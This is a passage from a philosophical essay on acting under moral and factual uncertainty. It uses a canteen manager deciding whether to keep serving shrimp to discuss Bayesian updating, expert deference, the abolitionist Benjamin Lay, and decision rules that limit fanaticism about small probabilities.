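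He applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and still trusts his own reason in most cases. He is also glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments this way, even though they are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, because only they can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

### What hearing the argument should change

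Alexander defends his stubbornness with Bayesian reasoning, the method of weighing evidence that Yudkowsky applied to the mugger. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument shouldn't change how likely he thinks its conclusion is.

Most people can tell good arguments from bad ones to some degree, so a persuasive argument is some evidence for its claim. Suppose the manager starts with a credence of 1%, and that 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones come with persuasive arguments. Out of 10,000 claims like the campaigner's, 100 are true, and 90 of those come with a persuasive argument. The other 9,900 are false, but 2,970 of them come with one too. Of the 3,060 claims with persuasive arguments, then, 90 are true. The manager should raise her credence from 1% to about 2.9%, and still think the campaigner is very probably wrong.

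If she were better at finding flaws, fewer arguments for false claims would persuade her. Suppose she were persuaded of only 3% of the false claims, or 297 of them. Her credence should then rise to 90/387, or about 23%. So the same argument can be strong evidence for a biologist but only weak evidence for a canteen manager.

The table adds a manager who can't tell good arguments from bad ones at all, and one who starts with a credence of 0.1%.

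| Share of false claims with an argument that persuades her | Credence afterwards, starting from 1% | Credence afterwards, starting from 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% (no skill) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 23% | 2.9% |

The lack of a persuasive argument can change the manager's credence more than a persuasive argument would. On the 30% figure, 10 of the 100 true claims and 6,930 of the 9,900 false ones lack a persuasive argument. If the campaigner has had every chance to make her case and it is still unpersuasive, the manager's credence should fall from 1% to about 0.14%. But the manager has to listen to the campaigner to find out whether her case is persuasive.

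### Why distrust doesn't settle what to do

With stakes of 1,000 and a cost of 5, the manager should drop the dish if her credence exceeds 0.5%. Her credence was already 1% before she heard the campaigner's argument, so she has reason to drop the dish whether or not the argument raises her credence to 2.9%.

To get below 0.5% this way, she would have to treat a persuasive argument as evidence *against* the claim. That makes sense only if false claims come with persuasive arguments about twice as often as true ones do. She has no particular reason to think this is true of shrimp biology, though it might be true in a trade where swindlers rehearse their pitches and honest people don't.

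Alexander says that he won't admit "even the slightest possibility" that the Bronze Age revisionist is right. His appeal to Bayes doesn't support that, because someone who sticks with a prior of 1% still admits a one-in-a-hundred chance. Alexander can treat that chance as zero because he does no harm if he is mistaken about the Bronze Age, but the manager can't assume that a mistake about her menu would be harmless.

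Distrust does matter to a manager who initially gives the claim a 0.1% chance of being true. Hearing the argument should raise that to 0.3% if she is poor at judging arguments, in which case she may keep the dish, but to 2.9% if she is good at it, in which case she should drop it. So the defence works when the claim was too improbable to act on before anyone argued for it and the listener knows that she is easily persuaded, but it can't show that the claim was that improbable.

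### Judging for oneself or deferring

Commenters on the original version of the essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Scott, 2013), thought Alexander gave up too easily. One, celandine13, used to believe the last thing she read but found she could learn to do better. She can't follow everything in a biomedical paper, but she can see whether the study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and whether a claim depends on five separate hypotheses. When a weird claim interests her, she looks at Wikipedia and one scholarly paper, then reads more if she is still unsure. Another commenter replied that some people with science PhDs sound just as confident and think global warming is a hoax.

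Chris Hallquist, who had followed the dispute between evolutionists and creationists, said that it eventually becomes clear who is right. Alexander answered that this dispute is unusual, because experts have rebutted creationists point by point, while historians rarely respond to pseudohistorians. The difference matters because a layperson who has read only one side can't know what it leaves out, however carefully she reads.

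The philosopher Michael Huemer argues more generally for deference in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* Anyone choosing between an instrument that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time would use the better one, even if the worse one were their own eyes. Experts who have spent years on a question are usually more reliable than a layperson, so she should accept their view where they agree. Where they disagree, she should suspend judgement, because she is unlikely to settle a question that they could not. Huemer imagines an undergraduate who has passed a course in critical thinking and announces, after careful study, that he has settled a hard question in metaethics. Hardly anyone would accept the answer just because the student had reached it, so it is odd to advise the student to accept it on that basis.

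Biologists disagree about whether farmed shrimp suffer, so on Huemer's view the manager should suspend judgement. But she still has to order next week's food, and for that she needs some credence, even a vague one. If a sizeable minority of informed people think that shrimp suffer, it would be strange for her to defer to the experts and still have a credence below 0.5%. So deference, which protects her from arguments like Velikovsky's, supports the campaigner in this case.

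Huemer allows an exception when the layperson has good reason to think that many experts are biased and have not seriously tried to weigh the arguments. The experts' intelligence doesn't help then and may make things worse, because clever people are good at rationalising. Moral claims about profitable practices are an obvious place to look for such bias.

### The eyeroll heuristic

The manager may find the campaigner so insufferable that she never weighs expert opinion. In their *Aeon* magazine essay *Why Moral Progress is Annoying*, the philosophers Westra and Kelly (2024) describe someone trying to eat a bacon sandwich while a vegan at the table lectures. The diner cares about animals and would act if a neighbour mistreated a dog, but the vegan is so preachy that the diner stops listening. Westra and Kelly call this the "eyeroll heuristic": if it's preachy and annoying, it's okay to ignore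 it.

Westra and Kelly trace the irritation to norm psychology, their term for the mental processes that let people follow local rules without thinking. When the rules change, or people travel somewhere with different ones, ordinary actions take effort and feel unpleasant, which they call affective friction. A tourist in Berlin feels it when a cyclist curses at her for wandering into the bike lane. It arises whether the new rule is better or worse. In the 1970s, employers told women who complained of sexual harassment that they were prudish and couldn't take a joke, and presumably found the complaints annoying. If changes for the better and for the worse are equally likely to annoy the manager, her annoyance is no evidence about shrimp, and she should stay at 1%.

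Westra and Kelly consider the objection that the irritation works like an immune system, keeping out harmful norms along with a few good ones. They reply that the function of norm psychology is instead to help people fit in with those around them. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because a reaction can be useful for keeping out harmful norms even if that isn't its function. A better answer is that if most proposed norms are bad, the manager should already have allowed for that in her starting credence, so her irritation at the campaigner gives her no reason to lower it again.

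Love of All Wisdom's *Moral regress is annoying too* (2024) defends rolling one's eyes at new norms. Its author describes himself as gender-fluid and half-Asian, and says white colleagues adopted new norms on his behalf without asking him. In 2019 a conference expected everyone to put pronouns on their name badges. He had not come out, so he had to out himself, break the rule or wear a badge that distressed him, and he chose the badge. He also cites a 2021 poll about "Latinx", a gender-neutral replacement for "Latino". Only 2% of the people it describes preferred the term, while 40% said it bothered or offended them. He thinks people jump on bandwagons with as little thought as they roll their eyes, and that Westra and Kelly offer psychological explanations only for opposition to change.

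He is right that enthusiasm is no better a guide than irritation. The Latinx poll is different because it records the reactions of the people a norm is supposed to help, which are evidence of whether it does. The manager can't get that kind of evidence from the shrimp, and the irritation she and her customers feel comes from people who would lose a dish.

### Benjamin Lay

The case of Benjamin Lay, a Quaker, shows the harm this kind of dismissal can do. In September 1738, at the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, held in Burlington, New Jersey, he told an audience that included many slave owners that slave keeping was the greatest sin in the world. He threw off his coat to reveal a military uniform, ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red pokeberry juice, and spattered the juice over the slave keepers to represent blood. The historian Marcus Rediker tells the story in Smithsonian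 magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of*. On another occasion, Lay stood outside a meetinghouse with one bare leg in deep snow. When people warned him that he would get ill, he replied that they pretended compassion for him but felt none for the slaves in their fields, who went half clad all winter.

Healey (2018), reviewing Rediker's biography in *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, writes that powerful Quakers found these performances annoying and the book Lay published that year unacceptable. They disowned the book in a notice that the *Pennsylvania Gazette* printed three times, and his own meeting at Abington expelled him. His first biographers respected his cause but not his manner. Quaker Theology's *The Fearless Benjamin Lay* quotes one of them, Vaux, as saying Lay occasionally showed "symptoms of derangement", and a leading modern historian of abolitionism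 also dismissed him as mentally deranged.

In 1758, twenty years after the protest, the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting began a process to discipline and eventually disown members who traded slaves. Lay heard the news shortly before he died. The Meeting permitted slaveholding itself for another 18 years. *Benjamin Lay ‘undisowned’ by four Meetings* (Hardy, 2018) reports that the last of the four Quaker bodies whose predecessors had disowned him reconsidered only in 2018. The minute, in Abington Friends Meeting's *Meeting Minutes*, calls him "a Friend of the Truth".

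A Quaker in 1738 who followed Huemer's main advice and deferred to the most respected people in the community would have deferred to slave owners. According to Rediker, at least three of Philadelphia's four leading Quakers owned slaves, as did most of the city's Quakers. Huemer makes an exception for such cases, and anyone could have seen that it applied. Lay also made it easy to ignore him. He called slave traders the spawn of Satan and prophesied death for Quakers who did not listen. A sensible listener could have doubted those claims and still been unable to reconcile keeping slaves with professing the golden rule.

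Eric Schliesser, replying to Westra and Kelly in Daily Nous' *Moral Progress & Moral Philosophers*, objects that collective action, rather than a moral elect, drives moral progress. The Quakers' 1758 decision followed years of agitation by ordinary members and did not come from one man's argument. But somebody has to listen before collective action can begin.

Being dismissed is not a sign of being right. Archaeologists dismiss Velikovsky, and we have forgotten most of the people whom everyone thought mad. Even if every society has moral blind spots, that doesn't show which of the people it dismisses has found one.

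People have sometimes done well to ignore persuasive arguments. A law student commenting on Alexander's essay had researched the history of eugenics and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. The United States Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell*, and only Pierce Butler dissented, without giving reasons. The student thought Butler was wrong about everything else and possibly just lucky. Whatever his reasons, he made a better decision than the colleagues who were persuaded.

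There is much more reason to distrust a clever argument when acting on it means harming someone. The eugenicists wanted the state to do something irreversible to people, which would be a grave wrong if their argument was mistaken. Lay's case is closer to that of a canteen that stops serving shrimp, since he wanted people to stop doing something to others, and the slave owners would have lost money if he had been mistaken.

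### Signs that a claim deserves a hearing

The manager can't judge every argument on its merits, but she can ask questions that require less expertise. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) suggests that a novice choosing between experts who disagree look at the arguments they exchange, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their expertise, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Some of this is nearly as hard to judge as the original question, since a layperson may not be able to tell who won the exchange or which credentials count. But a fallible sign is still useful if it accompanies true claims more often than false ones.

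Independent evidence is probably the most useful sign. If the manager finds two separate pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, her credence should rise from 1% to about 8.3%. If the second is only a leaflet repeating the first, her credence should stay at 2.9%, the level the first piece supports. The studies of how whiteleg shrimp respond to anaesthetic are stronger evidence than the campaigner's eloquence because the campaigner did not produce them and the manager can look them up. Lay had spent 18 months in Barbados, where he saw an enslaved man kill himself rather than submit to another whipping, but Quakers did not have to take his word for what slavery was like, because enslaved people were working in Philadelphia's kitchens.

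Support from informed people is some evidence for a claim if they reached their views separately and knew the objections. A hundred signatures from people who read the same essay are not much stronger evidence than one. A true claim can also easily lack such support at first. The abolitionist Benjamin Lay had a predecessor, Ralph Sandiford, who had published an indictment of slavery over the objections of the Quaker overseers, but Sandiford died in 1733 and most influential Quakers disagreed with them. A lack of supporters is weaker evidence against a claim when people lose their standing for defending it.

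Knowing whether the claimant stands to gain also helps. Guerrero points out in *Living with Ignorance* that a layperson often has no good reason to trust an expert's sincerity, even if she has no reason to distrust it, and that all the experts may be biased or have interests that differ from hers. The chicken wholesaler stands to gain from being believed, while the shrimp campaigner gains nothing except perhaps the satisfaction of winning. Lay boycotted everything that slaves produced, made his own clothes and lost his membership of the church he loved. His sacrifices are good evidence that he meant what he said, but sincere people can be mistaken, including terrorists, who give up even more. The manager should apply the same test to people who tell her not to worry, including the shrimp supplier and herself.

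Finally, she can ask whether the demand follows from the premises. If shrimp suffer when they die slowly in ice, she has reason to buy stunned shrimp or none, and the campaigner should welcome either. If cattle suffer, she has reason to stop serving beef, but not to buy this wholesaler's chicken when beans would do. She can test the wholesaler by proposing beans. Pascal's mugger fails this test more plainly, because someone with the powers he claims has no obvious use for a wallet. If a speaker insists on one remedy that benefits him, and demands it before she has time to check, she has good reason to think that he chose the remedy before the argument.

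Speakers can learn to imitate these signs. If the wholesaler finds out what the manager looks for, he can pay for a study, recruit a professor and send a friend with no stake in chicken to present the case. This costs him more than naming a larger number, so she can still use the signs to rule out lazy liars, and she can check the study. If his claim fails every test, though, he can still try to offset her lower credence by naming a larger harm.

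## Decision rules that limit the weight of small probabilities

Naming a larger harm helps the wholesaler only because the manager multiplies credence by harm. She could prevent this by using a different rule to combine the two numbers.

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets any probability, however small, of a large enough value outweigh any modest certainty. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson) defines this for gains: for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. The manager has the same problem with losses. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) describes an agent who accepts a bad outcome rather than take a minuscule risk of an astronomically bad one.

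A single choice can't show that a rule is fanatical. If the manager gives up a dish worth 5 because of a 1% chance of a harm of 1,000, she is responding to an ordinary risk. Expected value is fanatical because it would also require her to give up the dish at a credence of one in 10<sup>20</sup> if the claimed harm exceeded 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

### One case under five rules

Suppose she gives 1% credence to a moral view on which serving shrimp does 1,000 units of harm, and 99% to a view on which it does none. Continuing to serve shrimp brings 5 units of benefit either way.

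| Rule | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5 | Stop |
| Ignore credences below 0.1% | 1% is above the threshold, so still −5 | Stop |
| Cap any harm at 400 | 5 − 0.01 × 400 = 1 | Continue |
| Scale each moral view to the same range | 0.99 for continuing, 0.01 for stopping | Continue |
| Follow the likeliest moral view | The 99% view favours continuing | Continue |

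She scales the views by giving the best option on each view a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, then weights the scores by her credences.

The last two rules apply only to moral doubt. If she were sure that causing such pain is gravely wrong and doubted only that shrimp feel it, she would have just one moral view, so there would be nothing to scale. People should not handle factual doubt by acting only on the most likely possibility, because then the driver at the blind corner could speed up on the grounds that the road is probably clear.

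### Thresholds and how to divide a risk

Ignoring tiny credences is the most direct defence against a mugger. If the manager disregards anything below 0.1%, the mugger gets nothing however many lives he names, unless he first persuades her that his claim is more likely than that. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) lists thresholds proposed by Buffon (1 in 10,000) and Condorcet (1 in 144,768) in the eighteenth century and, more recently, by Bradley Monton (1 in two quadrillion). A credence of 1% is above all of these, so the manager could not use any of them to justify keeping her dish.

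Rules that ignore small probabilities can give different verdicts depending on how finely someone divides a risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile but have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both commanders ignore probabilities below 0.3%. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people inside. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with equal probability, and kill either 99 people or 101. Boris has one bad outcome at 0.4%, which he must consider, so he may not fire. Doris has two bad outcomes at 0.2% each, so she ignores both and fires.

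The manager could do the same with her 1% credence by splitting the claim into twenty equally likely versions, with harms ranging from 950 to 1,050. Each version would then have a credence of 0.05%, so under a threshold of 0.1% she would ignore all twenty.

People can also divide a risk by time. A danger with a 1 in 100 chance of striking this century has only about a 1 in 5.2 billion chance of striking in any given minute, if the chance is constant. Someone who ignored chances that small and decided afresh every minute whether to guard against the danger would never do so. This affects the manager's precautions against a kitchen fire more than her doubts about shrimp, because if shrimp suffer, they suffer every week.

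Barrett discusses a version called tail discounting, which avoids the trick with the twenty harms. The manager ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the worst ones only while their *combined* probability stays below the threshold. She treats the best outcomes the same way. She would then ignore only the worst of the twenty versions, and would still have to stop serving shrimp. Doris would also no longer be permitted to fire. But tail discounting doesn't solve the problem with the minutes, because the manager makes a separate decision each minute. She could assess a whole policy instead, but she would then have to decide how long a policy lasts and whether to count only her own canteen.

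Tail discounting can also fail to rule out a long shot. Suppose a donor can save a thousand lives for certain or fund research with a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of producing 10<sup>27</sup> happy lives. Under tail discounting, she should save the thousand. Now add a 1% chance that the 10<sup>27</sup> lives will exist whatever she does. An outcome that good is no longer too improbable to count, so the extra 10<sup>−18</sup> counts too, and she should fund the research. Barrett therefore leans towards ignoring tiny chances of *making* an enormous difference, however likely the outcome is anyway. Tarsney thinks that in nearly every practical case we slightly raise a chance that was already considerable, as a voter does for a candidate. But he objects to Barrett's approach because he thinks we ought to care about how well things turn out, not about the difference we make.

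Barrington points out other problems. Below the threshold, an agent is indifferent between a small risk and a far smaller one, and between a small chance of a bad outcome and the same chance of a much worse one. The agent also won't bet on a possibility she ignores, so if the manager treats a one in 2,000 risk of fire as impossible, she should refuse to pay a penny for fire insurance that would pay her a million.

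### Caps and additional victims

With the harm capped at 400 and a benefit of 5, the manager should stop only if her credence exceeds 5/400, or 1.25%. The cap means that a mugger gains nothing by claiming a harm of a trillion instead of 400, but it also gives no weight to real harm above 400. If the manager bought ten times as many shrimp, the harm would rise from 1,000 to 10,000, yet she would have no more reason to stop. Baker endorses Monton's objection that one more orphan's well-being matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted.

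A cap can take effect gradually. Baker gives the example of the formula 100 × tanh(*x*/100), which rises almost in proportion to *x* at first and then levels off at 100. An agent might have a credence of 99.999% in a moderate view, on which one option scores 10 and another scores 5, and 0.001% in a fanatical view, on which they score 5 and a million. Without the cap, the second option has the higher expected score, about 15 compared with 10, but applying the cap to each score puts the first option ahead, with 9.97 compared with about 5.

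This seems right, but the same formula gives a bad answer when both views are credible. Suppose the agent is 49% confident in a view on which option A is worth 100,000 and option B nothing, and 51% confident in a view on which A is worth nothing and B 10,000. The formula reduces both large values to about 100, so she chooses B, although A's possible value is ten times B's.

The effect of a cap also depends on what it covers. If it covers the value of the whole world, how much an act counts depends on how close the world already is to the cap. Barrett describes someone who is almost certain that the world contains ten billion people, but gives a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance that she is alone. One option adds 10<sup>60</sup> happy lives if the world is populated, and the other adds a single life if she is alone. If ten billion lives are close enough to the cap, it implies that she should choose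 the second. Similarly, if war and disease had already brought the world's suffering close to a cap, even a catastrophe in shrimp farming that we were certain of would hardly count.

### Giving each moral view an equal say

If the manager scales every moral view to the same range, the campaigner can't gain by multiplying all the figures in her moral theory by a million, because scaling reverses the multiplication. With scaling, the manager also doesn't need to find an exchange rate between theories.

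But equal scaling also prevents her from giving extra weight to a view on which the stakes really are higher. Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of what we owe the world's poor and in Dudeism, a religion modelled on the hero of *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. This person should surely spend much more on the poor than on bowling and White Russians, but equal scaling gives both views the same influence over what she does.

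With only two options and two views, equal scaling gives the same answer as following the most likely view, because it always favours the view that has more than half the manager's credence. The two rules can give different answers when she has a third option. In the earlier example, dropping shrimp costs 10, the harm is 300, and stunned shrimp cost 2 and remove 60% of the harm. On the campaigner's view, keeping the dish scores 0, buying stunned shrimp about 0.61 and dropping shrimp 1. On the other view, they score 1, 0.8 and 0. Under equal scaling, the manager should buy stunned shrimp once her credence in the campaigner's view passes about 25%, whereas by expected value she should do so at 1.1%.

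If she follows the most likely view, very unlikely views never affect her decision, but she also has to ignore views with substantial probability. Moller's dean, Frank, would choose the plan that saves him a little paperwork even though four of his ten advisers consider it a catastrophe, assuming his credences match their votes. The result also depends on how she divides up the views. If she has 40% credence in a view that permits the dish and 30% in each of two views that condemn it, then under the rule she should serve it even though she is 60% sure that it is wrong.

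Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) look for rules between these extremes in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. They first define fanaticism for moral views. A group of theories dominates if the overall ranking of an agent's options matches the ranking those theories would produce alone and differs from the ranking the remaining theories would produce. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that would dominate. A rule is "Pascalian" if it is *k*-fanatical for every *k* above zero, however small. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian.

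In one example, a firefighting robot has to choose between two rooms. It has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory under which the left room scores −1 and the right room −2, and 1% credence in a duty-based theory under which they score −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so a robot that maximizes expected score chooses the right room, even though it has 99% credence in the theory that favors the left.

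One alternative is to choose the option with the highest median score, weighting each theory by its credence. This sends the robot to the left and is not *k*-fanatical for any *k* below one half. But, as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge, a theory with more than half the credence then determines the choice regardless of the others. The other alternative is to trim the most extreme scores at both ends, up to a set share of credence, and average the rest. If the share is 10%, a high-stakes theory at 9% has no effect, while one at 11% can still determine the result. Szabo and colleagues suggest that moderate trimming may be the best compromise. Trimming 10% would remove the campaigner's 1%, so the manager would keep serving shrimp whatever the stakes.

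### Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that every way of avoiding fanaticism has consequences worse than fanaticism itself. He starts from a case he calls Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One distributes bednets and would certainly prevent one death with the money. The other funds research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The donation has a tiny chance of making the research succeed and bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Even if that chance is one in 10<sup>100</sup>, the research has the higher expected value.

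Wilkinson admits that his conclusion seems intuitively wrong to him, but he gives little weight to intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than an operation with no risk. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings give the manager good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1% chance is negligible, but weaker reason to distrust her feelings about a chance of one in 10<sup>100</sup>, since the studies tested no probabilities nearly that small.

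One of his main arguments is that people who avoid fanaticism have to rank similar choices inconsistently, and the manager's cap is an example. At a credence of 1%, a harm of 1,000 and a benefit of 5, she continues, because the cap limits the expected harm to 4, which is less than the benefit. If the harm and benefit are both ten times smaller, at 100 and 0.5, she should stop, because the harm is now below the cap and its expected size is 1. The verdict reverses even though the credence and the ratio of harm to benefit are the same.

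The argument works for any rule that isn't fanatical. Under such a rule, there is some sure gain *v* that a tiny chance ε of a larger gain, however large, can never beat. If that chance can beat a smaller sure gain, then multiplying both gains by the same factor until the smaller one equals *v* must change their ranking, even though the probabilities stay the same. If it can't beat any sure gain, then there are two probabilities between ε and certainty, as close together as you like, where no gain at the lower probability is better than even the most trivial gain at the higher. Similarly, with a threshold of 0.1%, the manager ignores a 0.099% chance of a harm of a million but gives up the dish over a 0.1% chance of a harm of 6,000.

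Wilkinson also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism must let her choices depend on events she can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. Barrett illustrates this with five equally likely states, using a 20% chance instead of a tiny one to keep the example simple. A gamble saves 1,000 lives in one state and none in the others, while a safe option always saves one. Suppose an agent prefers the safe option, but cares about the total value of history and doesn't know how well things went in Egypt.

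| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Egypt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gamble + Egypt | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option + Egypt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With Egypt included, the gamble gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, and the safe option gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The gamble is now plainly better, because it has the same chances with one result improved. Preferring it for that reason follows a principle called stochastic dominance. So her doubts about Egypt have reversed her choice, although she can't change what happened there. This table links the Egyptian values to the gamble, but Wilkinson gets the same reversal without any link if the agent's uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough.

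Wilkinson then supposes that the uncertainty is instead about the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have a lot to learn but could eventually establish exactly how well people lived. The agent would judge the gamble no better than the safe option whatever they found, yet she has to judge it better before they start digging. He considers this deeply irrational and prefers to accept fanaticism.

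### Barrett's reply

Barrett replies that the objection about Egypt applies to fanatics too. His key example, adapted from Russell, uses a pointer that is equally likely to land left or right and a coin flipped until it comes up heads. A gamble called Leftie saves 2 lives if the pointer lands left. If it lands right, Leftie saves 4 lives if the first flip is heads, 8 if heads first comes up on the second, 16 on the third, and so on without limit. Rightie is the same with left and right swapped. The two gambles have the same chances of the same results, so they must be equally good.

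Now suppose that the lives of people long ago depended on the same pointer and coin in exactly the way Leftie does. The agent can add either Leftie or Rightie.

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leftie added to Leftie | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | … |
| Rightie added to Leftie | 6 | 10 | 18 | 34 | … |

The two gambles are equally good by themselves, but adding Rightie is better at every probability. The example doesn't assume that anyone ignores small probabilities. Anyone who thinks that value has no upper limit must sometimes either let a past she can't change affect her choices or reject stochastic dominance. So dependence on ancient Egypt can't be a reason to prefer fanaticism.

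A fanatic could reply that this example needs infinitely many possible results, whereas the moderate's preferences reverse with only five. Barrett doesn't think this helps, because the reason for ignoring Egypt was that nobody can change what happened there. That is true however many ways things might have gone, and nobody can be certain that the number was finite. Barrett is right that the motivation is the same in both cases, but a moderate who relies on tail discounting still breaks the principle in simpler cases. She can avoid that by considering only the differences she makes, though Barrett concedes that she then violates stochastic dominance.

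Another argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one for certain, and saving vastly more with a very slightly lower probability seems better still. After enough steps, the agent prefers a gamble that will almost certainly save no one to saving one life for certain. Barrett compares this to the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. If the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague, each step will look harmless even though the whole series isn't. A vague threshold is also more plausible than Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768.

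Moderates can be exploited too. Suppose an agent considers only the difference her choices make and ignores any chance of 5% or less. She has a guaranteed million dollars. For a small fee, she swaps it for a 95% chance of a million plus a guaranteed $50, because she ignores the 5% chance of losing the million. For another fee, she swaps that for a 90% chance of a million plus a guaranteed $100. Compared with her original position, she now has a 10% chance of losing the million, which is too high to ignore, so she pays a third fee to get the guaranteed million back and ends up three fees poorer.

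Barrett says a fanatic would do even worse. Suppose she owns a ticket for a game that pays $2, $4, $8 and so on, depending on how many flips it takes to get heads. The expected payout is infinite, so she values the ticket above any finite sum. She pays a little to exchange it for a slightly better ticket on another coin, then learns what the new ticket has won. The prize is always finite, so she will pay any finite price to get the old ticket back. Neither scheme is much like a conversation with a wholesaler, who can exploit a fanatic just by stating a number, without tickets or a series of trades.

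Tarsney proves that nobody can follow anti-fanatical intuitions in every case, including those about small changes to an already substantial probability, without giving up at least one of three plausible principles. These are that preferences should not be cyclic, that a weak dominance principle holds, and that for any outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible. He suggests a middle position, on which rationality may require neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism, so an agent may have no settled preference between the sure thing and the long shot. On that view, the manager need not pay a mugger, but she can't say that paying is irrational.

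### Whether the remedies work for moral doubt

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who defend expected choiceworthiness, expect the best solution to fanaticism about facts to work for fanaticism about morality too. Baker doubts this. A cap works for someone sure that value has an upper limit, but the manager may have some credence in total utilitarianism, on which each additional victim adds as much harm as the last. Capping that theory replaces it with a different one, and she still has some credence in the uncapped version.

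She could instead apply the cap after she has consulted each theory, out of caution about long shots. But if she takes moral uncertainty seriously, she should also be unsure whether that caution is right. In Baker's example with the fanatical view, the uncapped rule favoured the second option by about 5, and the capped rule favoured the first by about as much. If the fanatical view put the stakes at a trillion instead of a million, the uncapped rule would favour the second option by about ten million, while the capped rule's preference would barely change. If she weighs the two rules by what is at stake under each, she will follow the uncapped rule even if she thinks it is probably mistaken.

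Baker also considers a theory on which people may disregard anything they know to be false, even if they are not completely certain. This lets people disregard Pascal's mugger, since they plausibly know that he has no magical powers, but it doesn't solve the problem for moral theories. Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe thought that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences, and hardly anyone can claim to know that they were wrong. Another moral theory can be made by multiplying all the stakes in an ordinary one by a million. Both versions imply the same choices for the same reasons, so it is hard to find an argument against only one of them. Outlandish stories about magic are usually worse explanations than ordinary ones, but the multiplied theory is not a worse explanation than the original.

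Baker raises the possibility that people ought to follow the correct decision theory even if they don't know which one it is, but leaves it to future research. This response extends externalism from morality to decision rules, and it gives no guidance to someone who is unsure which rule is correct. Another response is to accept fanaticism and spend one's time looking for the moral theory with the highest stakes, which would lead one to study comparative religion and mysticism. Baker considers avoiding this an advantage of rival approaches such as the moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to the agent's credence in it and bargain over what to do.

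### One in a hundred and one in 10<sup>20</sup>

The manager may have to act on a credence of 1% even after rejecting fanaticism. Ordinary safety rules deal with much smaller risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and airliners can fly with one engine out, so engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights. Pilots still practise for it, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Astronomers also look for asteroids big enough to devastate the Earth, although the chance of a collision is probably no more than about one in a million per century.

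The airline figure depends partly on how one divides the risk, because airlines operate millions of flights a year. But an individual pilot's training only slightly changes the total risk, and passengers would still be appalled if he skipped it.

A credence of 1% is 10,000 times larger than one in a million, while 10<sup>−20</sup> is 100 trillion times smaller. A threshold of one in a billion would exclude the mugger's claim but not the campaigner's. For her credence in the campaigner's claim to fall below even one in a million, the manager would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that it is wrong. She might be that sure if the claim depended on several unlikely conditions, but few people who have looked at the evidence on shrimp could honestly say they were.

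The two cases also differ in how often such gambles succeed. Monton objects to expected value because people live only once and make too few choices for extreme long shots to work out. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because countless people make moral decisions and some of their long shots will succeed. If 10,000 managers each gave up a different practice because of a well-founded 1% credence that it was wrong, about a hundred would have stopped a real wrong. At a credence of 10<sup>−20</sup>, almost certainly no one would stop a real wrong, even if everyone on Earth did the same.

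A cap can respect this difference if she sets it high enough. With a benefit of 5 and a cap of five million, she should stop whenever the alleged harm reaches the cap and her credence is above one in a million. The original harm of 1,000 is below the cap, so at 1% her expected loss is still 10 and she should give up the dish. If she gives a mugger's claim a credence of 10<sup>−20</sup>, her expected loss can never be larger than 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. She would still rank some choices inconsistently, but only when harms exceed the cap.

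She can't adjust equal scaling or the rule of following the likeliest view in this way. When she chooses between keeping the dish and dropping it, a moral view with a credence of 1% loses under both rules, however much is at stake. If she uses either rule to dismiss the campaigner, she has to explain why a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing a grave wrong deserves less care than a one-in-a-million chance of a plane crash. An externalist can answer that the first chance reflects only her doubts about morality, which don't affect what she ought to do, but if she rejects externalism she needs another answer.

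## Several possible catastrophes at once

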